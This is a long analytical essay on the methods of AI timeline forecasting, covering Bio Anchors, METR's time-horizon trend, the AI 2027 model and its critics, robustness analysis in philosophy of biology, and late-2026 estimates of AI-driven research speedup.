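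David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem with the requirement, in a critique that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020, so they would have supported much the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve by more than nine orders of magnitude in twenty years. If Schneider-Joseph is right, a margin of one order of magnitude was far too narrow.

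### Would a better analysis have caught the error?

Cotra discussed which parameters mattered most and gave readers a version of the model with adjustable numbers. Her model still put less than 10% on dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 all its authors thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is narrower than Cotra's transformative AI, but 2027 is four years before the date by which she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving.

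Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the reason within about two years of her report. Cotra gave the requirement a wide range but used single values for the rates at which computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, so no run of her model could combine a middling requirement with fast algorithmic progress. With growth fixed at 3.6-fold a year, eleven years of progress covers about six orders of magnitude, so AI could arrive by 2031 only if the requirement was very low. At 10.7-fold, the same period covers more than eleven orders of magnitude.

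Karnofsky defends Bio Anchors as a way to bound timelines. A bound depends on the extremes of the distribution, which a modeller loses by fixing an important number.

Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial if Cotra had given it a range, but that depends on the range. She knew of one other systematic study, by Katja Grace, and a colleague told her it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months, or growth of 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. If she had used that range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of three, algorithmic progress would have a first-order Sobol index of about 10% in the simple formula, against about 90% for the gap. Raising the top of the range to 3.0-fold increases the index for algorithmic progress to just over a quarter.

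An analyst reading the first result would have gone back to work on the anchors. The evidence available in 2020 did not suggest threefold progress, so a range based on it would have been too narrow and the index too small. Cotra could have avoided this only by making the range much wider to reflect how little evidence there was. Two studies, neither of them about language models, are not enough to rule out a rate twice as fast as either had found.

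The blogger Nostalgebraist came close without any formal method. He argued that Bio Anchors depended mostly on the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned that its forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about chips but right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weak numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, calls for transparent sensitivity analyses of influential models and for systematic comparison of their predictions with what happens.

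### What if the modeller already had an answer in mind?

The table of corrections assumes that Cotra would have left her other inputs alone if she had known the true rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted this. He suggested that social pressure might have more or less fixed her conclusion in advance, so that with a higher figure for algorithmic progress she would have chosen a lower one elsewhere and still reached a respectable date. He was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty. As evidence, he pointed out that Cotra later shortened her timelines in the same direction as the general mood, and that she attributed this largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

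Alexander replied that she had little room to adjust anything, because there was hardly any research on algorithmic progress and most of her other inputs turned out about right. The commenter answered that her later update made about five changes that shortened the timeline, and that none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model in 2020 could therefore have given an earlier date.

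That shows that she could have adjusted the inputs, but not that she did, and the commenter conceded that his theory is worryingly hard to test. Even so, the possibility is a problem for sensitivity analysis. If a modeller tunes inputs until the date looks sensible, the inputs are no longer independent, and changing one while holding the others fixed doesn't show what the modeller would have published if that input had been different. Future modellers could guard against this by asking different people to estimate each input and hiding the resulting date until all the estimates are in.

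### METR's two-year interval

METR's researchers ran a much more thorough analysis of their time-horizon trend in 2025. Kwa and colleagues wanted to know when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours. They disturbed their data in several ways, 10,000 times each, and recalculated the date every time. They redrew the tasks, the AI systems and the individual attempts at random, tried different statistical settings, and multiplied the human working times by random factors. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. (The paper gives the end of the interval as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. Only the first fits a width of two years.)

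The interval was narrow because every version of the data gave nearly the same slope. Horizons had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether their tasks resembled real work, and that the analysis covered neither. They also tried the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which put about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it was based on only seven AI systems.

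The faster trend now looks like the better guide. In March 2026 a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend would have implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November METR had measured horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at that pace. If the pace continues, AI will reach a working month around September 2027, most of a year before the 2025 interval begins.

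The comparison isn't exact, since METR took the 2026 figures from a newer and harder set of tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the trend. METR had already seen this in January 2026, when it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Starting from a horizon of about five hours, the shorter doubling time means the horizon reaches a working month roughly half a year sooner. The new doubling time was inside the old confidence interval, but METR points out that the interval was meant to cover a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in the enlarged set were carried over from the old one.

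METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even where few people finished the task or staff estimated the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the 2025 forecast by about eight months. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

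METR also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Resampling the tasks would not have revealed this, because the problem is the assumed shape of the curve.

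Kwa and colleagues also left out how well the tasks represent real work, and accounting for this pushes the date later. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If the same shortfall applied at 50% success, AI would reach a horizon of one working month on real tasks around March 2029.

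That is close to the middle of METR's 2025 interval, but only because the trend was too slow and the tasks were too easy, and these two errors happen to offset each other. Naam also finds that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. If so, March 2029 is too early. The 2025 interval only gave a range for when AI would reach a working month on tasks like METR's if horizons kept doubling at the 2019–2025 rate.

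## How can one tell whether the data or the assumed curve drives a forecast?

METR's interval assumed that time horizons would keep doubling at a steady rate. The AI 2027 timelines model gave almost half its weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examined the model's code and argued that METR's measurements gave this curve very little support. The AI Futures Project, which built the model, answered point by point in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding bugs and mistakes. Most of the checks in this exchange would work on any forecast that extends a curve.

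### The curve in question

"Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, and infinitely many curves fit that description. Lifland and Jurkovic described theirs in words, without an equation: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The equation follows from that description. If the first doubling takes T0 and each later one takes a fraction a less time than the last, then n doublings take

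t = T0 + T0(1 − a) + T0(1 − a)² + … = T0 · (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving for n gives the number of doublings by time t:

n = ln(1 − a·t/T0) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon is the starting horizon H0 doubled n times:

H(t) = H0 · (1 − a·t/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative because ln(1 − a) is negative. As t approaches T0/a, the bracketed term shrinks to zero and the horizon grows without limit. After that date, the formula no longer gives a meaningful horizon. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a complex number.

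The model's central values were 15 minutes for H0, 4.5 months for T0 and 0.1 for a. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at month 45, around the end of 2028. Here is the same curve beside a plain exponential with the same start:

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
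| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 220 hours | 19 billion hours (over nine million working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year the curves are only about 20% apart, well within the uncertainty of METR's measurements, but two years later their forecasts are very different.

The choice of curve also determines how much the other inputs matter. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was one and a half working months (about 250 hours), while Lifland's was ten years (about 20,000 hours). Lifland's stricter requirement adds about 28 months to the forecast if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

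The value of a matters a great deal on that curve. The horizon becomes infinite at month 90, in late 2032, if a is 5%, and at month 30, in late 2027, if a is 15%. Yet the original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, much as Cotra had used a single value for algorithmic progress. Lifland replaced the 10% with a range in his May 2025 update.

The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model then speeds up progress as AI contributes more to AI research, so even its "exponential" option grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal found the label misleading. AI Futures Project replied that the curve is exponential in effective compute, but accepted that the label could confuse readers and added a note.

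### Change an input that ought to matter

The formula for the infinite date, T0/a, doesn't contain the starting horizon. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 showed the effect of this by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An AI with that horizon could do essentially nothing, but the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035.

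The median moved and the peak did not because the simulation mixes several curves. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, they delay the superhuman coder by more than 13 years, which explains the shift in the median. On the superexponential curve they delay it by only 15 months, because nearly all the later doublings are extremely short, and those runs kept the peak in place. Checking only the median would have suggested that the model was suitably sensitive to the starting value, so it is worth running this test on each curve separately.

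AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It argues that growth is superexponential because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI should be on a much earlier and slower part of the same curve. With that change, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years and AI would need about 159 years to reach 15 minutes, so the forecast would no longer give an absurdly early date.

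In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model breaks at 15 nanoseconds but thought this mattered only to someone who wanted to start it there. That seems right for this flaw. Suppose the true horizon in early 2025 was 7.5 minutes, half of METR's estimate. Under the builders' rule, the first doubling would take five months instead of 4.5, and everything after it would happen five months later. The published code would have left out that delay, but five months is small next to the model's other uncertainties. The test is still useful because it shows that the early dates depend on T0 and a, and hardly at all on how capable AI was at the start.

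### Fit a rival curve to the same points

A good fit to past data is evidence for a curve only if other plausible curves fit worse. To check this, titotal fitted two curves to METR's points. One had the AI 2027 shape, with 9.5 minutes for H0, 4.6 months for T0 and 8.4% for a. On the other, the number of doublings after t years is 2.17t + 0.1t², so doublings keep getting faster but the horizon never becomes infinite. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and they give these horizons:

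| Years from the start | AI 2027 shape | Rival curve |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |
| 4.6 | infinite | 700 hours |

The curves nearly coincide over the years with data, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. Yet one curve predicts an infinite horizon before 2030, while the other predicts a horizon of about four working months.

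Curves that level off raise the same problem. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the early part of such a curve looks so much like an exponential that predicting a plateau before it begins is practically impossible. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and argued that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. It suggested that the abilities of base models had already levelled off, and that training models to reason had produced a temporary second burst of progress. It acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

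That fit depended on how the researchers measured error as well as on the shape they chose. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas Kwa and colleagues had fitted a straight line to its logarithm. With squared error, a 12-minute miss on a two-hour horizon counts 400 times as much as a 36-second miss on a 36-second horizon, so the newest models dominate the fit. METR's 27-hour measurements from November 2026 show that the plateau had not arrived, which nobody could have learned in February from how well the curve fitted the data.

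To show how wide the choice was, titotal drew six futures that someone could defend with METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points:

| Assumed future | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with Jurkovic's central values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
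| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The rival curve above | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the 2019–2025 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

The critic endorsed none of them. AI Futures Project fully accepted the point and wrote that this part of the critique would have fit well on its own blog. METR's results have since ruled out the first two rows, because 27 hours at 50% success is far below 250 hours at 80%.

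Even the points on METR's graph depend on an assumed curve, the S-shaped one that METR fits to each AI's results. Fithian describes this as a form of item-response theory, the statistical method that examiners use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty together. METR uses the time a task takes people as a proxy for its difficulty. A forecaster who draws a line through the horizons is therefore fitting a second curve to estimates that came from the first.

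### Run the model backwards

A *backcast* runs a forecasting model into the past, where its output can be compared with what happened. A rough one needs only simple arithmetic. In METR's data, GPT-3, from mid-2020, had a horizon of about two seconds at 80% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had the 15-minute horizon at which the AI 2027 model starts. That increase is 8.8 doublings, and it took AI companies about 57 months.

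If every doubling takes 4.5 months, 8.8 doublings take only 40 months. On the superexponential curve, earlier doublings take longer, so the same 8.8 take 69 months. Neither curve fits well, but the superexponential one fits somewhat better.

The published model did much worse than this with its superexponential curve, because of how it handled AI's help with research. It used a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. Lifland's central values were 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder. If x is the fraction of the way from one to the other, the code calculated the multiplier as

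m = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

The formula gives 3.06 at the halfway point. When x is minus one half, which represents the same distance into the past, it gives 0.40. That would mean AI tools made researchers less than half as fast in years when they barely used them. By titotal's calculation, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

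AI Futures Project conceded this one. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1:

m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

This gives 1.87 at the halfway point and 1.01 at minus one half, and it can never fall below 1. Before looking at the corrected backcast, the project collected six people's estimates of the multiplier for past models, and the new curve roughly matched them. The error had made the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

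Nine months was only part of the total correction. The project also fixed problems raised by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of its own. Together these changes moved the median of the time-horizon version, with Lifland's values, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift is longer than METR's 80% interval, and none of it came from new measurements of AI. The project still thinks a 30% chance justified taking 2027 seriously.

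Correcting the multiplier made the superexponential backcast look much better and the exponential one worse. In the published version, the exponential curve had seemed to fit because its doublings were too short for the early years, and the faulty multiplier offset this by slowing those years down. AI Futures Project says the corrected superexponential curve also fit well largely by luck, since nobody had run a backcast before publication. A model can therefore pass this test for bad reasons, but a failure is a strong hint to look for a mistake.

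The model's builders and titotal still disagree about how closely a model should match the past. titotal wants a model to fit existing data before anyone relies on it, while the builders treat backcasts as useful but not decisive. They point out that METR's trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and they doubt that a two-second horizon for GPT-3 means much. thezvi adds that the superexponential curve is supposed to describe something that begins in the future, so nobody should expect it to fit earlier years. That is a fair defence, but it means that past data can't be evidence for the curve.

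The successor model starts its simulation in 2012, so users can see the backcast alongside the forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model's dates are later largely because it predicts less speedup from AI before full automation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said part of the reason was that the old model had failed to account for software getting harder to improve.

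### Count parameters against data points

A curve with more adjustable numbers can always fit the same points at least as well. With as many adjustable numbers as points, it can usually pass through every point, but it then fits the random errors too and may predict the next point badly, a problem called *overfitting*. Kwa and colleagues had data on 12 leading AI models. An exponential with two adjustable numbers already accounted for at least 96% of the variation, so they decided that a more flexible curve would be more likely to overfit than to predict better.

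titotal counts 11 points and thinks they made the right choice. By the critic's count, a simplified version of the AI 2027 superexponential with research speedups has six parameters and the full version has nine. The benchmark-based version adds about five more.

AI Futures Project agrees that simpler models are better, other things being equal. But if it left research automation out of its model, for example, it would still have to adjust the forecast date by gut feeling, and it prefers to make that adjustment where readers can see it. thezvi points out that the builders set many of these parameters without trying to fit METR's data.

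That answers the charge of overfitting, since nobody can overfit data with a number they never fitted. It leaves the question of where the number came from. For the three parameters of the curve, the answers are quite different:

- H0 is METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- T0 is a compromise between several measured trends. Lifland and Jurkovic cite doubling times of 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on a different coding benchmark.
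- For a, Lifland told AXRP that the choice had been crude and that the value had seemed roughly reasonable.

The parameter with the least evidence behind it is the one that does most to set the infinite date.

Lifland took more care in the successor model. He estimated how much harder some jumps in horizon are than others, without looking at what his answers would imply. His estimates for the jumps from one to four hours and from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last. His estimates for the jumps from one to four weeks and from one to four years implied 30%. If applied to every doubling in the original equation, the 7% figure would make the horizon infinite at month 64, and the 30% figure would do so at month 15. He settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% gave a poor backcast. METR's data therefore had some influence, but mainly by ruling out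 an extreme value.

The measured inputs are also less solid than they look, because one new data point can support either the long-term trend or the recent one, depending on the start date. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of 26 minutes at 80% success. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, that implies a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the long-term trend. Counting from the forecasting model's publication on 1 April, AI Futures Project got about four months, in line with the recent trend. But it counted 3.2 months between April and August, when the true figure is 4.2. Correcting this gives a doubling time of a little over five months.

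### Check that the code does what the text says

The benchmark-based version of the model begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best human. But titotal read the code and found that it never used this curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. The curve gave roughly early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

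The critic first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word after learning that a table in the write-up listed the ranges. The AI Futures Project accepts that the text was unclear and has rewritten it. It maintains that forecasters may adjust a fitted curve by judgement, and notes that the write-up had explained one reason for doing so. It also largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose, and left it out of the successor.

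The unused curve shows how an assumption can decide a forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that scores would level off at about 2.0, and reported that moving this ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by around half a year. Every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, but with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the resulting curve implied that scores had almost peaked already. Titotal didn't believe that either, and Lifland and Jurkovic still think it was reasonable to estimate the ceiling from what METR considered achievable. Both positions make sense, but they mean that the scores alone could not determine a date.

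A graph on the AI 2027 website had a similar problem. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Two of the scenario's writers had cited new METR results that were close to the curve as support for their forecast, though one added that it was far too early to tell.

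AI Futures Project later found that the curve didn't match its caption either. The code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier. The project apologised but disputes how much the mistake mattered. It argues that the real model's central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked like even stronger evidence for early dates. That may be true, but people who compared new results with the graph were not testing the model.

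### The argument that doesn't rest on METR's data

The central dispute is whether horizons should grow superexponentially even without AI helping with research. Companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them, and Lifland and Jurkovic had taken this as a sign of accelerating growth. This was one of the original arguments, but it failed because shorter delays make progress look faster than it was, and the builders withdrew it. If one model is released seven months after it is ready and a later one after one month, their release dates are six months closer together than the dates they were ready. The builders also agree that the recent speedup in METR's trend is weak evidence, since it could be a temporary burst or a new steady rate.

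They now rely on two other arguments. The first is that an AI that can do a task lasting 1,000 years must already be good at planning, dividing up work and correcting its mistakes, and those skills should take it most of the way to 2,000-year tasks. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, however, may require many unrelated pieces of knowledge. titotal doubts that long tasks get easier in this way for AI, because it learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

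The second argument depends on METR measuring task length in human working time. If an AI eventually beats the best people at tasks of every length, its success rate stays at or above 80% at every length, so its horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential before then. AI Futures Project illustrates this with a human coder sped up 100 times. Suppose the coder has a 2% chance of finishing some very long task in one attempt, but can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognise a success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

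The critic objected that even a thousand-year horizon would describe an extraordinarily powerful system, and that an infinite one makes little sense. The builders reply that they are describing exactly such a system, and that it would get more time for longer tasks, as a person would. They admit that the horizon might instead be finite but enormous if success rates kept falling slowly as tasks got longer.

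On METR's definition, the builders' side of this argument is stronger. But their argument shows only that the curve must steepen before AI surpasses people at everything, and it gives no date for that. Horizons could double at a steady rate for decades and then grow much faster shortly before that point. AI Futures Project concedes that this is conceivable but expects the change to be more gradual and noticeable earlier.

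In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend. He now assigns about 90% probability to superexponential growth, up from 45% in the original model, and says his belief in it is not really sensitive to past data.

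In the original equation, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Reducing that figure to 1.9% is only a small change, but it moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite to 2045. After two years, the changed curve gives a horizon of 12 hours, compared with 10 hours for a plain exponential.

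## Does agreement between several false models count as evidence?

When forecasters can't tell from the data which curve to extend, they often try a second method and check whether it gives the same date. It isn't obvious that agreement should make them more confident if they know both methods rest on false assumptions, though most people do become more confident. *Robustness analysis* means checking whether a conclusion holds in models with different structural assumptions, and philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what it can prove.

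### Levins and the "independent lies"

Levins proposed the method in his 1966 paper on population biology. He worried that a result might depend on how a model simplifies the problem rather than on the model's essentials. He therefore suggested treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share one biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" when the models all lead to similar results.

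One of his examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. His first model had two kinds of habitat, and every type of organism had a fitness curve of the same shape. His second had a continuous range of habitats and let the shape of the curve vary. Neither model included genetics, so he built a third with one gene that had two variants, and again found that a varied enough environment favoured less specialised populations.

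Levins also described an agreement that he didn't trust. A standard equation for population growth is

dx/dt = r · x · (K − x) / K

where x is the size of the population, r is its natural growth rate and K is the number of animals the environment can support. The equation implies that species with a higher r have smaller populations on average. A colleague found the same result in a very different model, with many predators and prey and no K at all. But in both models a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended r to mean. The result can also reverse if outside predators kill a share p of the animals in each period. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, that is 500 animals if r is 0.2 and 800 if r is 0.5.

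So two quite different-looking models had agreed because they contained the same mistake.

### Weisberg's four steps

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned the idea into a procedure. His main example is the Volterra principle, which says that a poison that kills predators and prey alike will leave more prey relative to predators. In the simplest model, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

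dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = bVP − mP

The populations balance at m/b prey and r/a predators. A poison that kills both at a rate δ changes this to (m + δ)/b prey and (r − δ)/a predators. If r is 0.5, m is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, the prey increase by half and the predators decrease by a fifth.

An analyst following Weisberg first collects varied models of the same situation, such as one where prey numbers level off by themselves and one where a computer tracks each animal. The analyst then looks for a result the models share, which here is that the poison increases the number of prey relative to predators. Next, the analyst looks for the shared structure that produces this result, which is that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Finally, the analyst concludes that if a real population has this structure, then, other things being equal, the poison will have this effect.

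Biologists have to find out in the field which real populations have the structure, because the conditional doesn't establish that. Likewise, a set of timelines models might support the claim that *if* computing power and software keep improving at recent rates, AI will do nearly all AI research by some date. Someone still has to argue that those rates will continue.

### Agreement among models that are all false

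Orzack and Sober doubted that agreement between models could confirm anything in most cases. If analysts know that one of five models is true, but not which one, anything that all five imply must be true. The same holds if the five together cover every possibility. But if all five are false and some possibilities haven't been modelled, their agreement may reflect only what the modellers have in common. AI forecasts are in this position, since nobody believes any of the models literally or has a complete list of the ways AI progress could go.

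Weisberg can accept much of this, because on his account the confirmation comes from observing in the world the structure that the models share. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, another reply to Orzack and Sober, defends robustness analysis as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

In 2011, Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova raised the more practical objection that modellers often make a new model by changing a few parts of an old one, so the models in a set usually share their most important assumptions. Räz (2017), in *Volterra Principle Generalized*, similarly argued that the predator–prey models in Weisberg's own example are really versions of one general model, so their agreement is not agreement between independent models.

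In 2010 Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended a more limited use of robustness analysis in economics. Economists often worry that an idealisation has created their result. If they replace it with a different assumption and the result survives, they have some reason to think the idealisation wasn't responsible. None of the models has to be true, but the replacement mustn't introduce the same error in a different way. Economists learn nothing from this about the assumptions they left in place.

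This defence holds up well because its claim is so modest. To conclude more from agreement, an analyst has to know how likely the models are to be wrong together.

### How shared errors weaken agreement

Suppose five models each output yes or no on whether some kind of AI will arrive before 2028. Each has an 80% chance of outputting yes if the true answer is yes, and a 40% chance if it is no. One yes therefore doubles the odds, which raises a 50% probability to 67%. If the models' errors are independent, five yeses multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, which raises the same 50% to 97%.

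Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five take their answer from the same input, in which case they are bound to agree. The probability of five yeses is

- 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.564 if AI will arrive before 2028
- 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ = 0.205 if it won't

The odds now rise by a factor of only 2.7, which gives a probability of 73%. The last four models add six percentage points instead of thirty. Ten unanimous models would be slightly *less* convincing than five, raising the odds by a factor of only 2.3, because such complete agreement suggests that they share a source.

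### The extrapolations of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues published several simple forecasts of the superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers.

| Method | Main input | Date | Further speedup from automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's "research taste" in a straight line | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 | Left out |
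| Extend the speedup of human labour exponentially | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their own work | Mid-2028 | Left out |
| Extend the levels of automation | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | Left out |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point of AI capability | Staff reports, or an assumption that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier | December or July 2027 | Only as part of the rising trend |
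| Tom Davidson's toy model | An assumption that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Sometime in 2027 | Included |

Research taste is skill at choosing and judging experiments. The capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The two research-taste dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

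Most of the data behind the five methods that seem to point to 2027 or soon after comes from one company, Anthropic, including the automation graph and the staff reports. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the staff reports as informal polls that employees answered with emoji reactions. By October 2026, the polls gave a 12-fold speedup.

Estimates of the recent pace of progress depend heavily on a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times with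 other companies' models included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check which figure is best.

A rough calculation shows how far this one number could move a date. Suppose the September 2027 forecast assumes ten months of progress at twice the old pace, which equals 20 months at the old pace. At 1.4 times the old pace, the same progress takes 14 months and the date moves to January 2028. At 1.1 times, it takes 18 months and the date moves to May 2028. So a forecast of "by mid-2028" could still be right despite a fairly large error in the pace, as long as the forecasters are right about how much progress is still needed.

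They also had to decide how much of the speedup was due to AI. METR tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. That is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74. Using METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2 gives 1.3.

Tadepalli thinks even METR's 80% is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but not faster growth in the computation that researchers use for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much computation for experiments as the trend implied, progress would be 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI, according to one model. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more computation.

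He also cites a survey by a different company, OpenAI, whose median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes researchers' work about 1.3 times faster, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. Multiplying that by the 1.24 from experiments gives roughly 1.4, the figure METR gets when it includes other companies' models. This may be a coincidence, and Tadepalli expects the true effect of AI to be somewhat higher than the survey suggests. But the result is much less dramatic than the Anthropic polls imply, and none of the November methods started from it.

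The agreement does still show that the 2027 dates don't come from assuming a runaway feedback loop, which is the kind of conclusion that Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defended. Three of the methods leave out any further speedup from automated research, and two of them still give 2027. When the forecasters included the feedback, by running the full AI Futures Model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median moved earlier, to February 2027.

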